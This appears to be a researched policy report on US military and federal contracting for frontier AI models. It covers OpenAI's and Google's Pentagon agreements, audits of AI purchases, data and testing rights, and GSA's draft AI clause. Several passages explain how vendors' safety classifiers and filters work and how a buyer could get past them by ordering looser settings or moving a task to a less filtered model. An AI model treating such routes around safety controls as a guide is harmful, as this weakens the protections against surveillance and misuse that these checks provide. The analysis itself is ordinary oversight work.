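OpenAI's two remaining protections are technical, and existing law does not require either. The company deploys its models only through the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a computer aboard a drone. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety stack, the software that checks a model's inputs and outputs. The stack includes classifiers, programs that detect particular kinds of content.

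OpenAI can enforce these limits itself because it runs the safety software. That is a real advantage over Anthropic's purely contractual limits.

Cloud-only deployment rules out a drone that carries the model on board and uses it without a connection. It does not rule out all fully autonomous weapons, although OpenAI argues that it does. Bloomberg noted that automated decision systems can also run in the cloud, although they are easier to control or cut off there. A model in a data center could choose targets and send the coordinates to an aircraft with no language model on board. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI's models would turn spoken commands into digital instructions in a $100 million Pentagon competition on drone swarms. OpenAI considered this consistent with its usage policies.

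Classifiers can examine only the text and data that pass through the system, but the contract's limits depend on purpose and legal authority. A request to sort 10,000 phone records by location may look the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or to protesters in Ohio. A person with the right clearance would have to investigate doubtful cases, and OpenAI has not explained how its staff would do so.

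It is also unclear who prevails if the safety stack blocks a lawful request. DoD could argue that "all lawful purposes" entitles it to an answer. OpenAI could point to its "full discretion", but that phrase comes from its own description, not from the contract language it quoted. Altman told employees that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the contract, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

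DoD's position here is hard to reconcile with its case against Anthropic. If OpenAI can update its classifiers whenever it likes, it comes much closer than Anthropic did to having the "operational veto" that Michael warned of in his risk memo.

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if DoD broke the terms, "as with any contract". But termination rights in an OT are negotiable, and OpenAI has not published the termination clause. An American whose data the military misused might be able to sue under the Constitution or a statute, but probably not under this contract. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar, calls setting such rules through individual deals "regulation by contract". She doubts that it is well suited to surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026).

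### Eight companies and several kinds of agreement

Altman had asked DoD to offer the same terms to every AI company. On May 1, 2026, the department announced agreements with eight companies: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* describes the purpose as "lawful operational use" on networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems.

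The announcement does not identify the type of any agreement. A Pentagon spokesperson said that some companies were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). DoD did not disclose any payments or say when the models would be available. The public evidence on the instruments is uneven:

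- OpenAI used the February 27 modification of its 2025 prototype OT.
- Google amended an existing Pentagon contract on April 27, according to Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026). This was most likely its own 2025 prototype OT, because The Intercept describes the classified deal as a follow-up to that work.
- xAI had reached a deal for classified use by late February. The Intercept describes it in the same way as Google's, so a modification is likely here too, but neither side has confirmed it.
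- Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle supply the computing infrastructure as well as AI. All three already sold cloud services to DoD under an IDIQ contract from 2022. DoD could have placed orders under that contract, but it has not said whether it did.
- Nvidia's agreement covers its open Nemotron models, according to TechSpot. The type of agreement is not public.
- Reflection, a startup that had not yet released a model, called its arrangement a "shared understanding", which may mean that it had not sold DoD anything yet.

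The announcement therefore lists signed contract amendments alongside what may be little more than a statement of intent. In July, Warren requested the full text of all eight agreements from DoD and asked whether their terms were identical and why it had chosen Reflection. According to her letter, DoD had given Congress no details of the contracts except that they permitted lawful operational use.

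DoD can run an open model on its own computers, where the developer cannot monitor it, filter its answers or switch it off. A restriction on use would depend entirely on the license or contract, as it did with Claude. But DoD's evaluators can inspect and modify an open model directly, which they cannot do when the developer withholds the weights. Nvidia's models may therefore be the easiest of the group to test, though this improves oversight only if DoD assigns someone to test them.

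### What Google agreed to

Google's agreement is the best known after OpenAI's because of reporting by The Information, a technology news outlet. The parties agreed that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control", as quoted in eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’*. The agreement gives Google no right to "control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

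Google's clause explicitly includes target selection, which OpenAI's published language does not mention, but it is weaker in other respects. It uses "should not" where OpenAI's language uses the firmer "shall not". Its exception for human oversight can be read as applying to surveillance as well as weapons, in which case the clause would permit mass surveillance under appropriate supervision.

The larger difference is in who controls the safety software. OpenAI says it keeps full discretion over its own, while Google agreed to adjust its safety settings at the government's request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026). DoD can thus ask Google for much the same thing that the disputed text of P00003 would have required of OpenAI, and it may not need to modify the agreement each time.

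Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called its limits "aspirational language with no legal restrictions". Google said it still opposed domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight". Turner's description seems to fit the sentence on use. If Google can neither veto a use nor insist on its own filters, it has few ways to act on its opposition other than ending the contract.

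There is less evidence about the other companies. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted terms similar to Google's, but Axios described Google's contract as more permissive than OpenAI's. Both reports can be right if the contracts give the same permission for lawful use but differ on control of safety software. DoD was already required to follow its existing policies on autonomous weapons and respect Americans' civil and constitutional rights, and *US DoD enters agreements with frontier AI companies amid Anthropic fight* (Whitford, 2026) cites a source familiar with the May deals who said DoD had agreed to do both.

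The released Google and xAI documents have no oversight section like OpenAI's, though the two companies' unreleased agreements for classified networks may.

Having several suppliers makes DoD less dependent on any one of them, which was Michael's stated reason for the deals. It also gives DoD less reason to accept a strict limit from one company. If OpenAI's filters block a task, an official may be able to give it to Gemini with looser settings or to an open model with no outside filter. The protection against a given use may then be only as strong as the most permissive of the available agreements, unless DoD applies its own rule to all of them. Warren asked how DoD chooses a model for a task and how it compares the models' accuracy.

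### The models on GenAI.mil

Most DoD employees encounter these companies' models on GenAI.mil, a separate portal for unclassified work. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and officials said that ChatGPT, Grok and Claude would follow. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) came out on February 9, three days after the company signed modification P00003. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the modification may also have covered the portal.

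ChatGPT took almost seven more months to arrive. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that DoD added a version called ChatGPT Mil to the portal on August 31, 2026, along with Grok, which Starshield AI supplies. Both are cleared for Impact Level 5, the highest level for sensitive unclassified data. ChatGPT Mil is meant mainly for document-heavy work such as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

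*GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the portal had 1.3 million users by May and almost 1.7 million by July. More than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors are eligible to use it. DoD has cited the number of users and prompts as signs of success, but these figures do not measure how often the models' answers were right.

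The contract language OpenAI published was for classified networks, and the company has not said whether the same terms apply to ChatGPT Mil. As of early December 2026, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok appear to be the only frontier models on the portal, and DoD never added Claude.

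## What audits of AI purchases found about testing, data rights and expertise

GAO examined 13 AI purchases for its April 2026 audit. DoD made four of them, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) four, the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) three and the General Services Administration (GSA) two. One was NIPRGPT, the Air Force's own chatbot, which it offered to staff across DoD before the department opened GenAI.mil. The auditors analyzed 44 contracts and agreements signed between September 2018 and February 2025, and interviewed the officials who ran the purchases.

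The auditors chose the 13 cases for variety, so the sample can't show how common any problem is across the government. They found the DoD cases through a classified list of more than 200 AI activities because DoD, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. The newest of the 44 agreements also predates the first frontier AI agreement by about four months.

Officials at the four agencies and at the Department of Commerce described six areas of difficulty:

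- finding technical experts, such as data scientists, to help write requirements and judge proposals
- protecting government data and securing intellectual property rights
- fitting fast-changing products into traditional purchasing schedules and contracts
- defining requirements and contract terms
- testing early and continuing to evaluate a system after award
- understanding prices and total cost

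This list comes from interviews, so it reflects what officials find hard. GAO does not report how many of the 44 agreements required testing or secured data rights, which would have been stronger evidence.

### Four defense purchases

| Purchase | Buyer and purpose | Type of agreement |
|---|---|---|
| NIPRGPT | Air Force: a chatbot for staff across DoD | An order under a partnership intermediary agreement |
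| Project Linchpin | Army: shared infrastructure for AI, and services for testing it | Contracts that include software licenses |
| Maven | National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency: models that find potential targets in imagery | Contracts, including small trial contracts |
| Cyclops | Army: targeting for the XM-30 infantry combat vehicle | Not stated |

For NIPRGPT, the Air Force ordered expert help under its partnership intermediary agreement with the Wright Brothers Institute, rather than using a standard contract or an OT. Under this kind of agreement, a nonprofit works with companies and universities on the government's behalf to speed up the transfer and licensing of technology. GAO groups these agreements with OTs because they also fall outside the FAR.

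Officials told GAO that DoD first funded Maven without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold vendors accountable for the weekly deliverables that agile development depends on. They put more AI requirements into later contracts and are now adding metrics and performance standards before awarding the next ones. They also gave several vendors small contracts to try out their products before committing to larger purchases. The Maven contracts in the audit appear to be separate from Palantir's contract for the Maven Smart System.

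The word "contracts" suggests that these were FAR contracts. If so, the FAR's prescribed clauses did not supply the missing performance terms, and someone would have had to write them, as an agreements officer would for an OT.

The Cyclops case mostly concerns price. Companies proposed license fees of around $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million a year for the fleet, on top of the cost of the vehicles. The Army rejected the proposal and is looking for a cheaper arrangement. Linchpin officials warned that buyers often budget for training a model and overlook the infrastructure that supports it afterward. Repeated testing is a similar cost, and a program that hasn't budgeted for it may skip the tests even if its contract allows them.

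### OTs and standard contracts for AI

GAO describes OTs as flexible but says they carry a risk of less accountability and transparency than standard contracts. It cites its earlier audits of COVID-19 contracting as evidence of that risk. GAO does not identify any of the 13 purchases as an OT, and its only example of OTs for AI is the four $200 million agreements, which it covers in one sentence. The audit therefore provides little evidence about how OTs for AI have worked out. GAO also thought it was too soon to tell which ways of buying AI work best.

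The audits' most direct example of a contract hindering testing comes from the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), part of DHS, which wanted generative AI to help communities write plans for reducing damage from natural disasters. Officials could not award a new contract in time, so they used an existing one. It limited the AI terms they could add, and they could not require the vendor to test the product after award. An officer negotiating an OT could have asked for those tests, although a new negotiation might also have missed the deadline.

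Offices that order AI through DoD's large enterprise agreements run the same risk.

### Services, and features that nobody requested

Most of the agreements GAO studied in depth were for services, in which the vendor provides AI on an ongoing basis, often through a software subscription. GAO concluded that a service can often be the better choice because AI needs continuing assessment. Officials who managed some of the most sophisticated systems in the sample also thought the quality of a vendor's service affected results more than the quality of its algorithms did.

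The auditors reasoned that AI systems, as federal law defines them, keep learning from new data. Most deployed language models stay the same until the developer releases a new version, but the auditors' conclusion still holds because developers keep replacing the models and users keep finding new tasks for them. A service contract can set a performance standard for the whole period and let the government withhold payment when the vendor misses it.

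Buying AI as a service also makes testing harder, because the model usually runs on the vendor's computers. Evaluators have only the access that the contract provides, and the vendor may retire a version before they finish testing it. An agency that buys a service therefore needs explicit testing rights even more than one that receives its own copy of the software.

Agencies sometimes acquire AI without setting out to buy any. GSA bought software for tracking building maintenance, and the vendor added a customer-service chatbot that GSA had not requested. The VA bought medical software that included AI for detecting seizures. GAO notes that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but that without AI terms in the contract, they risk unexpected costs and "model drift", a decline in reliability over time.

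Palantir's addition of Claude to Maven followed a similar pattern, with much higher stakes. A contract for any large software platform could require the vendor to notify the agency of each new AI feature and keep it off until the agency has tested it. The clause would cost little and work in an OT or a standard contract.

### Testing that continues after the award

Officials from the National Institute of Standards and Technology told GAO that no well-defined universal tests for AI exist yet, because AI services are so varied and complex. An agency therefore has to choose tests that suit its purpose and repeat them as the model changes.

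GSA staff repeatedly run the same performance tests on the models in USAi, a platform that gives agencies access to several companies' models. They use the results partly to decide whether a new version is worth its price, which is often much higher. Buyers therefore have a financial reason to keep testing, as well as a safety reason.

FEMA used a vendor's model to find damaged buildings in aerial images. Officials noticed in testing that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwellings, and they expected more errors in regions that did not resemble the training images. They told the vendor but did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, so staff elsewhere could have relied on the model without knowing its weaknesses. DHS told the auditors in February 2026 that it had retired the system.

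DoD has added time pressure. In the January 9, 2026 memorandum that also required the "any lawful use" clause, Defense Secretary Hegseth told the CDAO to arrange with vendors for the newest models to be deployable within 30 days of public release. The memo makes this "a primary procurement criterion", according to *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a Navy officer's paper for a Naval Postgraduate School symposium. Courtney reports that the military services routinely take three to six months or longer to authorize software for their networks.

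The memo also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not set by statute, which could in principle include testing rules that exist only in DoD manuals. Hegseth reasoned that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment." DoD needs test results to know whether a month-old model is better and safer than the one it replaces.

Some of the delay comes from repeated work. Courtney explains that each service decides for itself how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model that predicts aircraft engine failures, and the Navy wanted to adapt it for ship turbines, the Navy's testers would not have to accept or even read the Air Force's results. Common standards would let the Navy's testers reuse the relevant parts and spend their time on what differs at sea. This reuse would require contracts that let one service share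 its results with another.

### Why data rights decide who can test

A license to use a model does not automatically include the right to examine it. In August 2025, DoD published *Intellectual Property Strategies for Artificial Intelligence Programs*, guidance for officials who negotiate these rights. Trope's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that DoD needs the developer to license the rights to use, maintain, repair and upgrade an AI system throughout its life. DoD needs these rights partly to make sure new training data aren't making the model perform worse.

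DoD learned this partly from buying weapons. It usually sought rights to the technical data needed to operate, maintain and install equipment and to train its users, but those rights generally did not cover upgrades, so DoD depended on the original manufacturer for later work. In 2006, GAO found that missing data rights had limited the military's plans for maintaining systems such as the C-17 and F-22 aircraft, according to Trope.

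DoD needs fewer rights to test a model than to upgrade it. It does not have to own the model or receive its weights, but its evaluators, including any outside laboratory it hires, need permission to run the model for testing, not just for ordinary work. They must also be able to keep the outputs, share the results and find out which version they tested.

They also need suitable test data. A 2024 DoD testing manual, which Courtney quotes, requires the government's test data to be "independent of the contractor's training data". Otherwise, a model can score well by reproducing answers from its training data.

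Suppose an Army office tests a model on 400 questions from old repair manuals, and it answers 95 percent correctly. The office then writes 400 new questions of similar difficulty, and the model answers only 80 percent correctly. The model may have done better on the first set because the developer trained it on the manuals. To find out, the office needs information about the training data, which developers often treat as a trade secret. If the contract doesn't provide that information, the office can still write new questions, but that takes time and expert staff.

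If the contract lets the vendor keep the office's prompts and train on them, the next version of the model may have been trained on the new test questions. A clause that limits the vendor's use of government data therefore protects future tests as well as privacy. GAO reports that GSA's contract language for USAi restricts vendors' access to data from chats.

FEMA officials could not share the results of their damage model with other federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. They regretted this mainly because sharing could have helped disaster recovery, but a state agency with its own building inspections could also have used the results to check the model's accuracy.

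Officials get these rights mostly through the developer's license under a standard contract, and by negotiation under an OT. In both cases, they have to know what to ask for before they sign.

That knowledge is hard to acquire. Maven officials held a two-day meeting of lawyers, program staff and contracting staff on data rights and contract wording, but told GAO afterward that they still needed more training. Some officials with established AI programs advised putting ownership of government data ahead of buying algorithms. That makes sense for testing, because an agency that controls a good set of test data can use it on any company's model.

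Developers have reason to resist broad requests for rights, because a right to modify a model could expose its most valuable secrets and a published test result could hurt sales. DoD may get further by requesting testing rights separately from upgrade rights, since granting testing rights requires a developer to give up much less. DoD's dispute with Anthropic is unlikely to have helped it obtain either. Trope argues that DoD turned a coherent strategy for acquiring rights into a conflicted one when it resorted to threats and punitive measures against the company.

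### Missing clauses and missing experts

DoD recognized the need for standard wording years before the frontier agreements. In its June 2022 responsible AI plan, it directed the CDAO to develop an Acquisition Toolkit with other offices. The toolkit was to include clauses on testing, performance monitoring and data rights, and criteria for evaluating AI systems. According to GAO, it was still under development in September 2025, two months after the last of the four frontier awards.

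In June 2023, GAO found that DoD had issued no department-wide guidance on how its components should acquire AI, Inside Defense reported. DoD has since moved faster on permitted uses than on testing. In January 2026, Hegseth required standard "any lawful use" language, four months after auditors found the testing clauses unfinished.

Agencies also need staff who can apply a contract's clauses. VA officials told GAO that they struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they lacked technical expertise. At DHS, a shortage of data scientists and cybersecurity experts delayed work on a system for detecting network attacks. Maven's managers addressed the problem with teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers and product managers. An expert on such a team can tell the contracting officer whether a promised accuracy rate is meaningful for the task.

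Every agency in the audit said it had been left to work out how to buy AI on its own. DoD, DHS, the VA and GSA did not systematically collect lessons from their purchases because their policies did not require it. For example, the VA dropped a system that searched veterans' survey answers for signs of suicidal thoughts after concluding that it wasn't enough of an improvement to justify the cost. Officials didn't write down what they had learned, although the VA had several other AI projects on suicide prevention.

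GAO recommended that all four agencies require officials to collect such lessons, including contract clauses that worked, and submit them to a GSA website that White House purchasing guidance had called for. DoD agreed in March 2026, but its one-sentence reply, which GAO reprinted, gave no plan or deadline. DHS promised to finish by July 31 and the VA by August 1. In July 2026, GAO still listed all four recommendations as open.

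A small office with one AI purchase would benefit a great deal from seeing what Maven's lawyers had already negotiated.

### The Inspector General's work on AI

The DoD Inspector General has examined AI several times, but it has twice narrowed its plans and left out questions more closely related to contracts. It first did so in its *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020). The auditors originally planned to cover ownership rights in AI data and technologies as well, according to StratML's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data*, a copy of the recommendations. The final objective was to assess governance standards and protection against cyber threats, according to the Inspector General.

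A DoD Inspector General audit found that four DoD components and two contractors did not consistently apply required security controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *DoD IG*. *Pentagon watchdog finds military's AI data, technologies at risk of cyberattack* (Doubleday, 2020) reported that these weaknesses left AI projects open to unauthorized access. The Inspector General recommended better monitoring for unusual activity and better control of data centers, server racks and keys. The audit predates today's frontier models, but it is still a useful warning that a security requirement does little unless someone checks whether the contractor has met it.

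The second case is the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's ...* (2024). The evaluators planned to cover the CDAO's purchases of AI too, but dropped that part after finding enough problems with the office's strategy and policy to concentrate on those. They said they would consider a later evaluation of how the office buys and develops AI.

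The CDAO's charter, the directive that defines its authority, was due on June 1, 2022. Two years later it was still a draft, as was the plan for carrying out DoD's 2023 AI strategy. The office had absorbed four older organizations, and more than 60 official documents still listed them as owners. The drafts canceled or incorporated only six of those documents. Officials from the CDAO and the DoD chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and therefore about who was responsible for it.

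The CDAO replied that it was already carrying out the strategy under existing guidance, and it gave the evaluators a finished plan before they published their report. DoD issued the office's charter a few days after the report came out, according to Federal News Network. That was about seven months before the office signed the first of its frontier agreements, so the late charter can't excuse any gaps in them.

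A more recent audit examined how the CDAO runs Advana, a data platform that collects information from 437 systems across DoD and other agencies and offers AI tools to analyze it. The DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW's Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026), issued in May under the office's secondary name, covered the 387 systems that do not handle financial data.

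The CDAO had connected 78 of the 387 systems without a data sharing agreement, which sets out each side's duties and any restrictions on the data. Auditors also checked the access forms for 29 users with special privileges and found that 26 forms did not support those privileges. Some forms lacked signatures, and 14 were for contractors whose listed access had expired, in one case in May 2019. The CDAO had no general checks on whether incoming data were accurate and complete, and did not automatically tell the owners of source systems when a transfer failed.

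Officials blamed staff shortages and turnover, and said they had not thought the security standards applied to every source system. The auditors answered that DoD's rules allow no exceptions. They made 12 recommendations and considered the CDAO's response adequate for only two. For example, the CDAO declined to sign agreements for all 78 systems because it planned to reserve agreements for unusual cases. Separately, MeriTalk reports that Hegseth has ordered a restructuring of Advana that would create a new platform for combat and intelligence data.

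The DoW Inspector General did not test whether Advana's data were wrong, and users of the three source systems it studied closely had built their own checks. Still, the findings matter for AI testing, because evaluators who take a test's correct answers from a platform with unreliable data may fail a good model or pass a bad one. The audit also found that the CDAO had not consistently followed its own procedures for data agreements, which suggests it may struggle to enforce data terms in a contract.

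None of these audits reviews the terms of the four frontier agreements. An auditor with access to the full text could determine whether each agreement requires tests before operational use, lets the government share the results, and gives GAO access to records. The Inspector General's postponed evaluation of the CDAO's AI purchases would be an obvious place to check this.

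## Government-wide AI deals and the attempt at a standard clause

The CDAO negotiated its frontier agreements one company at a time. The General Services Administration (GSA) settles prices and terms with a vendor once and then lets thousands of offices order under them. In 2025 it used this system to offer federal agencies frontier models for $1 or less. The next year it drafted a single AI clause for its contracts. The first draft would have let the government test every model it bought and stopped vendors from restricting how it used them.

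### How schedule contracts work

Agencies buy much of their commercial software through GSA's Multiple Award Schedule, a catalog of preapproved vendors. Each vendor holds an IDIQ contract with GSA. Offices order directly from the vendors, which pay GSA a small percentage of those sales. Defense offices, civilian agencies, Congress and the courts can all order from the catalog, and state and local governments can use it to buy information technology.

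Schedule contracts typically include the vendor's standard commercial license, as the law firm Wiley notes in *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* (2026). GSA's regulations make some license terms unenforceable, such as a promise that the government will cover the vendor's legal losses. They also prevent a vendor from materially changing its license without a signed modification, so a developer can't tighten its usage policy for schedule customers just by posting a new version online.

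GSA checks a vendor's prices and terms before listing a product, but it does not test whether a model suits an office's intended task.

### Frontier models for a dollar

In August 2025, GSA announced that Anthropic would offer Claude to all three branches of government for $1. OpenAI offered ChatGPT for $1 per agency for a year, and Google offered Gemini for 47 cents. In September, xAI offered two versions of Grok for 42 cents per agency for 18 months. GSA negotiated these prices under OneGov, a program in which it deals directly with software makers.

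If an Army personnel office had ordered Claude under the August offer, it would normally have started from Anthropic's usage policy in the form GSA had accepted. The terms the CDAO had negotiated with Anthropic a month earlier would not have applied. If the office had ordered Grok instead, it would have started from xAI's policy. GSA had fixed each vendor's terms for every buyer, but the terms differed between vendors. The office would also have needed separate security approval to put either model on a military network.

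An agency that has paid $1 can't put much pressure on a developer by withholding payment. Its leverage comes from future business and shrinks as employees get used to the product. FedScoop reported that by summer 2026, millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under OneGov deals that were a month from expiring.

### What memorandum M-25-22 requires

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending and management for the president, set rules for AI contracts in April 2025. Its memorandum M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, lists subjects that agencies' contracts should address but leaves the wording to each agency. They include:

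- ownership and use of government data, with a ban on training commercial models on nonpublic agency data unless the agency consents
- privacy
- protection against dependence on one vendor, such as the ability to move data to another system
- testing and monitoring throughout the contract
- the risk controls OMB requires for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that serves as a main basis for decisions with serious effects on people's rights or safety.

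The memo applies to contracts that agencies award through solicitations issued since fall 2025. It binds agencies, not vendors, so a developer must allow testing only if the agency writes that requirement into the contract. The memo does not require an "any lawful use" license.

The memo covers DoD but exempts AI used as part of a national security system. That category includes classified systems and weapons but not routine administrative systems such as payroll. A chatbot that helps a Pentagon office write job descriptions on an unclassified network therefore probably falls under the memo, while Maven and the agreements for classified networks do not. The four frontier awards of summer 2025 came before the memo took effect for new solicitations.

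### The March 2026 draft

On March 6, 2026, GSA proposed standard wording on these subjects for schedule contracts in a draft titled *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). Its terms on permitted use went well beyond the memo's. Vendors would grant the government an irrevocable license to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose". The system also "must not refuse" a request because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", although the vendor would not have to retrain the model or change its weights.

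That exception left the rule unclear. If a separate filter blocked requests to rank neighborhoods for immigration raids, the vendor would apparently have to turn the filter off. If the model itself refused them because of its training, the vendor could cite the exception, but the government could argue that the training reflected a discretionary policy.

The draft defined "Government" as anyone entitled to buy through GSA under two sections of federal law. One of those sections lets state and local governments order information technology, so a county sheriff's office might have received the same license as a federal agency.

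The clause would override any conflicting vendor terms. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) pointed out that these included terms the government had already accepted. But the draft let the parties to an order agree to revise several paragraphs, including the one containing the license. A civilian agency could therefore have accepted a vendor's ban on facial recognition, for example. A defense office would have had less freedom to do so because of the Pentagon's own "any lawful use" rule.

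Its other provisions gave the government a good deal of information and control:

- **Data.** The government would own its prompts, the model's outputs and any custom versions of the model. The vendor could not train on government data, would have to restrict and log its employees' access to it, and would have to delete it when the contract ended.
- **Disclosure.** Within 30 days of award, the vendor would have to list every AI system it used. On request, it would have to provide existing documents on known biases, limitations, performance and some of its testing methods.
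- **Testing.** The government could run its own automated tests on the deployed model at any time. The vendor would have to supply the tools for this.
- **Changes.** The vendor would have seven days to report a change it had found to materially weaken the model's safeguards. It would also have to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before retiring the old one.
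- **Incidents.** The vendor would have to report a confirmed or suspected security incident within 72 hours, send daily updates and keep the relevant logs for at least 90 days.

The testing provision would have given every buyer the right to require tests after award, which FEMA had lacked. The draft also treated the government's test questions as government data, so vendors could not train on them.

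The incident provision was narrower than it looked because it used the definition of an incident from a federal information security law, which covers threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information, and violations of law or security policy. If a model invented medical evidence in 200 summaries of benefit claims without any breach of security, the vendor might not have to report the errors within 72 hours, even though people could lose their benefits as a result.

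### Why vendors and civil liberties groups both objected

Groups with different interests objected to the license. The Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, warned that the draft risked "materially compromising" the government's efforts to adopt AI, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group. NetChoice (2026), a technology trade association, asked GSA to narrow the license and protect developers' proprietary work. ARI warned that the license would override vendors' guardrails.

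In a joint comment, CDT, EFF, Protect Democracy Project and EPIC (2026), four groups that work on civil liberties and democracy, called the draft's likely result "the worst of both worlds". They expected some vendors to remove safeguards and more responsible ones to stop selling to the government. They also saw the draft as part of a wider effort to put political pressure on AI companies through purchasing, citing the president's February order against Anthropic. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) added that the government interprets surveillance law loosely.

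GSA had a reasonable case for uniform rules, since vendors' policies differ and can change for purely commercial reasons. But it could have addressed both problems by setting its own list of prohibited uses or by requiring vendors to keep their policies fixed for the length of an order. The March draft instead removed vendors' limits without replacing them.

Smaller vendors objected that they would be responsible for their AI suppliers' compliance with the whole clause, even when they could not negotiate those suppliers' terms. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs and accepted its AI supplier's standard agreement by clicking through it.

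### What changed in June

GSA extended the comment period to April 3, kept the clause out of its next schedule update and published a revision on June 17. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) compares the two drafts in detail.

| Subject | March draft | June revision |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts covered | Schedule contracts for AI capabilities | All GSA contracts in which a large language model processes government data, with exceptions for common commercial products and incidental use |
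| Government's license | Any lawful government purpose | The purposes and scope of work in the contract or order |
| Foreign AI | Prohibited | Vendors must maximize their use of models under US control |
| Vendor staff's access to government data | Only where strictly necessary, with a log | Automated controls prevent staff from viewing it in normal operations |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Vendors make commercial efforts to comply | Vendors must ensure compliance |
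| Revising the clause for one order | By agreement, for several paragraphs | No equivalent provision; changes need the contracting officer's written authorization |

Lawyers disagree about whether GSA kept the rule against refusals. Letson, Fuentes and Delmare (2026), in *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors*, list it among the provisions that stayed. Jenner & Block concluded that GSA had removed it, as did Wiley in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). Removal is more likely. In August, EPIC (2026) and three other groups called the draft "substantially improved" and listed the removal of the "all lawful purposes" requirement as one of the improvements.

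The revised clause still overrides conflicting vendor policies, so vendors' limits may not hold. If an order's scope of work includes searching social media for threats and the developer's policy forbids it, the agency could argue that the clause's license prevails. The official who writes the scope of work would then largely decide what the model may do. A defense office could try to satisfy the Pentagon's rule by describing its purpose as any lawful DoD work, which would restore much of the March license for that order.

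Under the revision, vendors would also not have to disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). Government testers could still put their own questions to a model, but they could not use the clause to obtain its weights for closer examination.

### Safeguards that work against each other

The stricter limits on vendors' access to data protect privacy, but they could also stop a developer from noticing misuse. A developer that is not allowed to read government prompts has little chance of seeing that an office is using its model to monitor journalists. The four civil liberties groups warned in April that even the looser March wording could hinder routine safety checks. *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), from the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement,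 a vendors' association, asked GSA to clarify whether the June wording prohibits human review for safety or abuse. GSA could allow cleared staff to do such review, with each review logged where the agency can see it.

The "unbiased AI" principles, from a July 2025 executive order, create a similar problem for testing. They require a model to be truthful and a "neutral, nonpartisan tool". The coalition objected that no current model can guarantee truthful answers and that neutrality has no objective test. EPIC and its partners worried more that the government could choose its own benchmarks, find a model biased and end the contract, which would pressure developers to suit the politics of whichever administration was in office.

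The testing right is valuable because it lets an agency check safety and accuracy without the vendor's permission, but it also makes this kind of pressure possible. The June revision gives vendors some protection by requiring an agency to explain the basis for its finding and give the vendor a chance to fix the problem before terminating the contract for bias. Publishing the bias tests after use would protect vendors better, though GSA would then have to write new questions.

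A vendor that fails to fix the problem could owe the cost of removing its model, up to a percentage of the contract's value that the contracting officer sets. Under the $1 offers, a vendor would owe at most a dollar even if the officer set the cap at 100 percent.

### Who has to comply

The revision defines four roles in supplying a model: developing it, hosting it, configuring it, and delivering the finished product. Each role has its own duties, which the prime contractor must pass down. A contractor can instead obtain a signed statement that the supplier has met the requirements. The coalition replied that major AI providers offer standard terms and don't issue such statements for individual contracts. It suggested that GSA negotiate government terms directly with frontier developers and publish a list of those it had accepted.

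That proposal is sensible because GSA already negotiates prices with several of these developers and has far more bargaining power than a 200-person reseller. It would not work as well for open models. The Professional Services Council, which represents government contractors, called the duties on developers of open-weight models unworkable (PSC, 2026). A developer that posts its model for anyone to download may not know that a federal contractor is using it, and may have no reason to sign anything.

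The coalition also asked GSA to define AI incidents separately from ordinary security incidents. Its main concern was duplicate reporting, but a separate definition could also cover the invented medical evidence in the earlier example.

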